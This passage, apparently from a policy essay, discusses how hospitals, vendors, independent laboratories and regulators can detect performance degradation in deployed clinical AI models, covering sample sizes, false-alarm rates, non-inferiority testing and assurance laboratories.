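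A deployer can also accept more false alarms when missing a failure would do more harm than a false alarm. Suppose the hospital tests only for a fall in performance and allows a 20% false-alarm rate. Its power to detect the five-point fall in accuracy rises to about 90%, and a clean result lowers the chance of degradation from 20% to 3%. For the ten-point fall in sensitivity, power rises to just over half, and a clean result lowers the chance to 13%. But only about half of the accuracy alarms and two-fifths of the sensitivity alarms would indicate real degradation. This false-alarm rate is reasonable if staff respond to an alarm by reviewing more records or calling the vendor, but not if they switch off a useful model.

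Some standard advice instead favours a low false-alarm rate. Ba suggests 1% for drift tests in critical applications, and 95% power when missing a real drift would have very serious consequences. A company with enough data can achieve both. But if the hospital adopted the 1% rate for its comparison, its power to detect a five-point fall in accuracy would drop from 57% to 33%.

Value-of-information methods estimate how much a sample would improve a decision, rather than how precisely it would measure performance. Sadatsafavi and colleagues apply them to the choice between treating nobody, treating everybody and treating the patients whom a model flags. The expected value of a sample is the average net benefit of the choice made after seeing it, minus the net benefit of the best choice available now. For a model that predicts which covid-19 patients will deteriorate, they calculate that 306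 patients would give 90% assurance of identifying the best of the three strategies, while the same assurance of a sufficiently precise calibration slope would take 1,181. Increasing the sample from 522 to 1,181 would raise its expected value by only 8.8%.

Small samples can therefore be enough to decide whether to use a model at all. But 43% of the covid-19 patients deteriorated, so 306 patients would include about 131 outcomes. The hospital in the running example would need four years to see that many outcomes.

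The method also shows when a check cannot affect a decision. Suppose the model's sensitivity falls from about 80% to 60%, so that it catches 20 patients a year instead of 26. If staff accept nine false alarms for each extra catch, the model still has a net benefit of about 16 catches a year, compared with zero for treating nobody. A hospital whose only alternative was to treat nobody would keep the model whatever the check showed, so the check would have no value. The check has value if its result could lead the hospital to lower the alert threshold, demand a repair or buy a different model.

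The value of a sample also grows with the number of people the decision affects. Sadatsafavi and colleagues write the net gain from N cases as

M × V − W × N,

where M is the number of times the decision will be made, V is the expected gain each time, and W is the cost of each extra case in the same units. Suppose a study would add one net catch per 1,000 patients. For a hospital that will use the model on 1,200 patients over three years, it is worth 1.2 catches. If the answer applied equally to 200 such hospitals, it would be worth 240, for the same cost. A hospital that weighs only its own patients may sensibly decline to pay for a study that would be well worth it for all the hospitals together.

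Staff can sometimes find a fault from a single error, without a significance test, because one error can be strong evidence of a particular fault if they can trace its cause. In the running example, the model misses about six patients a year, so a clinician could review every one. If a change in how the laboratory records a test causes a third of the misses, the chance that at least one of the six involves this fault is 1 − (2/3)⁶, or 91%.

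Such reviews work best for faults with a visible cause, such as a missing input or a wrong unit. They work less well when a model is slightly worse at ranking patients, because no single case looks unusual. They also require the hospital to find out which patients the model missed. In the minority group, the model misses only one or two patients a year, so the chance of seeing the laboratory fault there is between a third and a little over a half.

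### Reversing the burden of proof

In the usual test, a model passes unless the data show that it has got worse, so a model that has got worse is more likely to pass when the sample is small. Even when Dolin and colleagues allow for a tolerable fall in performance, their test still raises an alarm only if the data show a larger fall. They describe the test as useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but the absence of an alarm in a small sample does not demonstrate it.

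A regulator could instead require a non-inferiority test, which looks for evidence that a model's performance has fallen by less than a stated margin. The test assumes that performance has fallen by the full margin, and the model passes only if the data provide enough evidence against that assumption. The 5% error rate now limits the chance of passing a model that has declined by at least the margin, and power is the chance of passing a good one.

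Suppose the target is 90% accuracy and the margin is five points. The hospital has to show that accuracy is above 85%, and wants an 80% chance of succeeding if the true figure is still 90%. The one-sample formula gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.85 × 0.15) + 0.84 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05]² ≈ 280.

If the hospital compares two periods and nothing has changed, it needs

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.09 + 0.09) / 0.05² ≈ 445

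patients in each. The table gives the numbers for several claims, assuming that the model still performs at its original level.

| What the hospital has to show | Cases needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is less than 5 points below a fixed 90% | 280 patients | 8 to 9 months |
| Accuracy is less than 2 points below a fixed 90% | 1,550 patients | almost 4 years |
| Accuracy has fallen by less than 5 points between two periods | 445 patients in each | just over 2 years in all |
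| Sensitivity is less than 10 points below a fixed 80% | 120 patients with the outcome | almost 4 years |
| Sensitivity has fallen by less than 10 points between two periods | 200 patients with the outcome in each | more than 12 years in all |
| Sensitivity in the minority group is less than 10 points below a fixed 80% | 120 minority patients with the outcome | nearly 20 years |

The hospital could meet the requirement for accuracy every year, but it would usually fail the one for sensitivity, even with a good model. The model would have to catch at least 28 of one year's 32 outcomes for the hospital to show that sensitivity is above 70%. A model with a true sensitivity of 80% would catch that many in only about one year out of five.

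Reversing the burden makes a pass more informative than a failure. If the model passes this sensitivity test, the chance that its sensitivity has fallen to 70% drops from 20% to about 2%. If it fails, the chance rises only to about 24%, because most good models fail too. A regulator that switched off every model that failed would deprive patients at small hospitals of many good models. The reversed burden makes most sense when a safe alternative exists, such as keeping the old version until the new one has passed.

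The margin also needs a fixed starting point. If each new version only has to be less than five points worse than the last, four updates in a row could all pass and together reduce accuracy by almost 20 points. Measuring every version against the original standard prevents this.

### Who can test, and who can act

Since deployers cannot do all of this alone, a rule has to divide the work. The table compares the four main candidates.

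| | Data | Interest in the result | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Model versions and development data, but often few outcomes from customers | Gains from a good result | Can repair the model for every customer |
| Deployer | Its own cases, outcomes and working practices | Wants a model that works, but pays for the checks | Can change how it uses the model, or stop |
| Independent laboratory | Large data sets from partner sites | Depends on who owns and pays it | Can publish results, if its contracts allow |
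| Regulator | Mostly what others report | Protects the public, with limited resources | Can order repairs or withdrawal, if the law allows |

Vendors are well placed to test whether a new version is worse than the old one, because they have both versions and can repair the fault. But Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release. Angus and colleagues note that developers of tools exempt from FDA clearance tend to test what they advertise. For example, the maker of a billing tool may show that it raises revenue without checking its effect on patients.

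An independent evaluator can collect enough cases to compare groups and test several vendors' products on the same people. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, using 202,886 eye-screening visits in north-east London. They invited 25 vendors of systems for detecting eye damage caused by diabetes, and eight took part. The systems processed the images on a secure server, without access to the human graders' findings.

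The systems caught between 83.7% and 98.7% of patients who needed referral, and between 95.8% and 99.5% of patients with the most severe form of the disease. They wrongly flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible disease, a much wider range. For one system, that rate varied by 44 percentage points between groups of patients.

Rudnicka and colleagues needed about 200,000 visits to compare three ethnic groups precisely on the rarest outcome. The hospital in the running example would take 500 years to see that many patients.

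The 17 vendors that did not take part in the study may have had worse products. In *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025) describe an earlier US study in which seven systems caught between 51.0% and 85.9% of patients who needed referral. These results were worse than the vendors had reported, but the researchers withheld the product names at the vendors' request, so buyers could not tell which to avoid. Cleland and colleagues, some of whom worked on the London study, want evaluators to name every product tested, list every company invited and repeat the tests as new versions appear.

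### Assurance laboratories

Nigam Shah, John Halamka, Suchi Saria and colleagues proposed a permanent version of such testing in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024). The laboratories would measure a model's performance and bias, including for subgroups of patients. They could also study how clinicians work with the model and simulate what would happen if a hospital with limited staff acted on its output. Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development* reports that Shah and colleagues also considered local, government-run and commercial laboratories, and suggested starting with a few laboratories that tried different approaches.

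CHAI, the coalition that later wrote guidance with the Joint Commission, took up the idea. It first expected about 30 laboratories to open within the year, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. But Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* reports that CHAI certified its first provider only after a 16-month effort. The provider combines BeeKeeperAI's software with patient data from two medical schools, Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta, and began with models for chronic heart failure.

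When the testing provider opened, no vendor had a model in testing or waiting to be tested. BeeKeeperAI's chief executive said that many products were not ready, and that another validation could cause trouble for companies already selling theirs. Vendors can decide whether to publish their results. The provider cannot test a model on a customer hospital's own data, so a hospital that wants local evidence must get it elsewhere.

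CHAI's members raised other problems at a meeting described in Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*. Vendors who pay for a test may expect a stamp of approval, while hospitals that pay will get as much testing as they can afford. A laboratory that specializes in one kind of model may not find enough customers to survive. Hospitals and companies worry about revealing intellectual property to a laboratory inside a competitor. Small rural hospitals need outside tests most, but data from large health systems may not represent their patients.

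Some Republican lawmakers objected that CHAI's largest members, including Google and Microsoft, might judge smaller competitors. CHAI said this would not happen. Its chief executive told Politico that smaller firms could join the coalition and help set the standards, that small rural health systems could also become laboratories, and that tests on existing data would cost less than trials at several sites (Reader, 2024).

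The alternatives also have problems. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* warns that small hospitals would be at a disadvantage if every provider had to build its own laboratory, and that laboratories run by large AI developers would raise ethical concerns. A government laboratory would avoid the vendor's conflict of interest but would need public money. Angus and colleagues cite the precedent of electronic health records, which more than 97% of US health systems adopted within a decade with the help of $35 billion in federal spending.

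Outside tests are most useful when combined with local ones. Suppose a good outside test lowers the chance that the model is five percentage points below its stated accuracy from 20% to 5%. A local accuracy check that finds no problem would then lower it to about 2%, while the same local result without the outside test would leave it at 10%. The outside test has to cover the version the hospital uses, and it cannot rule out a fault in the hospital's data feed.

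Clinical laboratories already use methods that could help detect that kind of fault. ADLM, an association for laboratory medicine, argues that laboratories' existing rules on validation and proficiency testing could guide the oversight of AI. In proficiency testing, an outside body sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their answers. A vendor or regulator could likewise send every hospital the same 50 artificial patient records. If the model is supposed to be identical everywhere, any difference in the scores would reveal a wrong version, setting or data connection. Hospitals would not need their own outcome data for this test.

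### What rules could require

A rule should require deployers to state the minimum detectable difference whenever a check finds no significant change. The hospital could report that it found no significant fall in sensitivity between two years with 32 outcomes each. It would add that the check had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 48%, but only a 15% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70%. It should also give the interval for the change it measured. If the model caught 26 of the 32 patients in both years, the measured change would be zero, plus or minus about 19 percentage points.

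A rule that doesn't require these figures rewards weak checks. A hospital that compares two groups of 50 patients has only about a 12% chance of detecting a five-point fall in accuracy, so it is more likely to report no problem than a hospital that compares two groups of 400.

Deployers should also decide before the check which measure matters, how large a fall in it they will tolerate and what they will do if it falls further. They need a plan for inconclusive results, which small samples will often produce. For example, a hospital might keep using the model while a clinician reviews a random sample of the patients it did not flag.

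Vendors would have to support these checks. Besides announcing updates and letting deployers share their results, vendors could publish their own results for each group, including the number of outcomes, and keep the old version running long enough for deployers to test both versions on the same cases.

A regulator could use statistical power to decide who does which test. A deployer would run a test itself if the test had at least 80% power to detect a failure of the stated size within a year. Otherwise, it would send its counts to a pool or an independent evaluator. The hospital in the running example would itself test for a five-point fall from a fixed accuracy target, which takes about 250 patients. It would contribute its 32 outcomes, and the six from its minority group, to a shared test of sensitivity. The regulator would also have to name who runs the shared test and who must act if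 it detects a failure.
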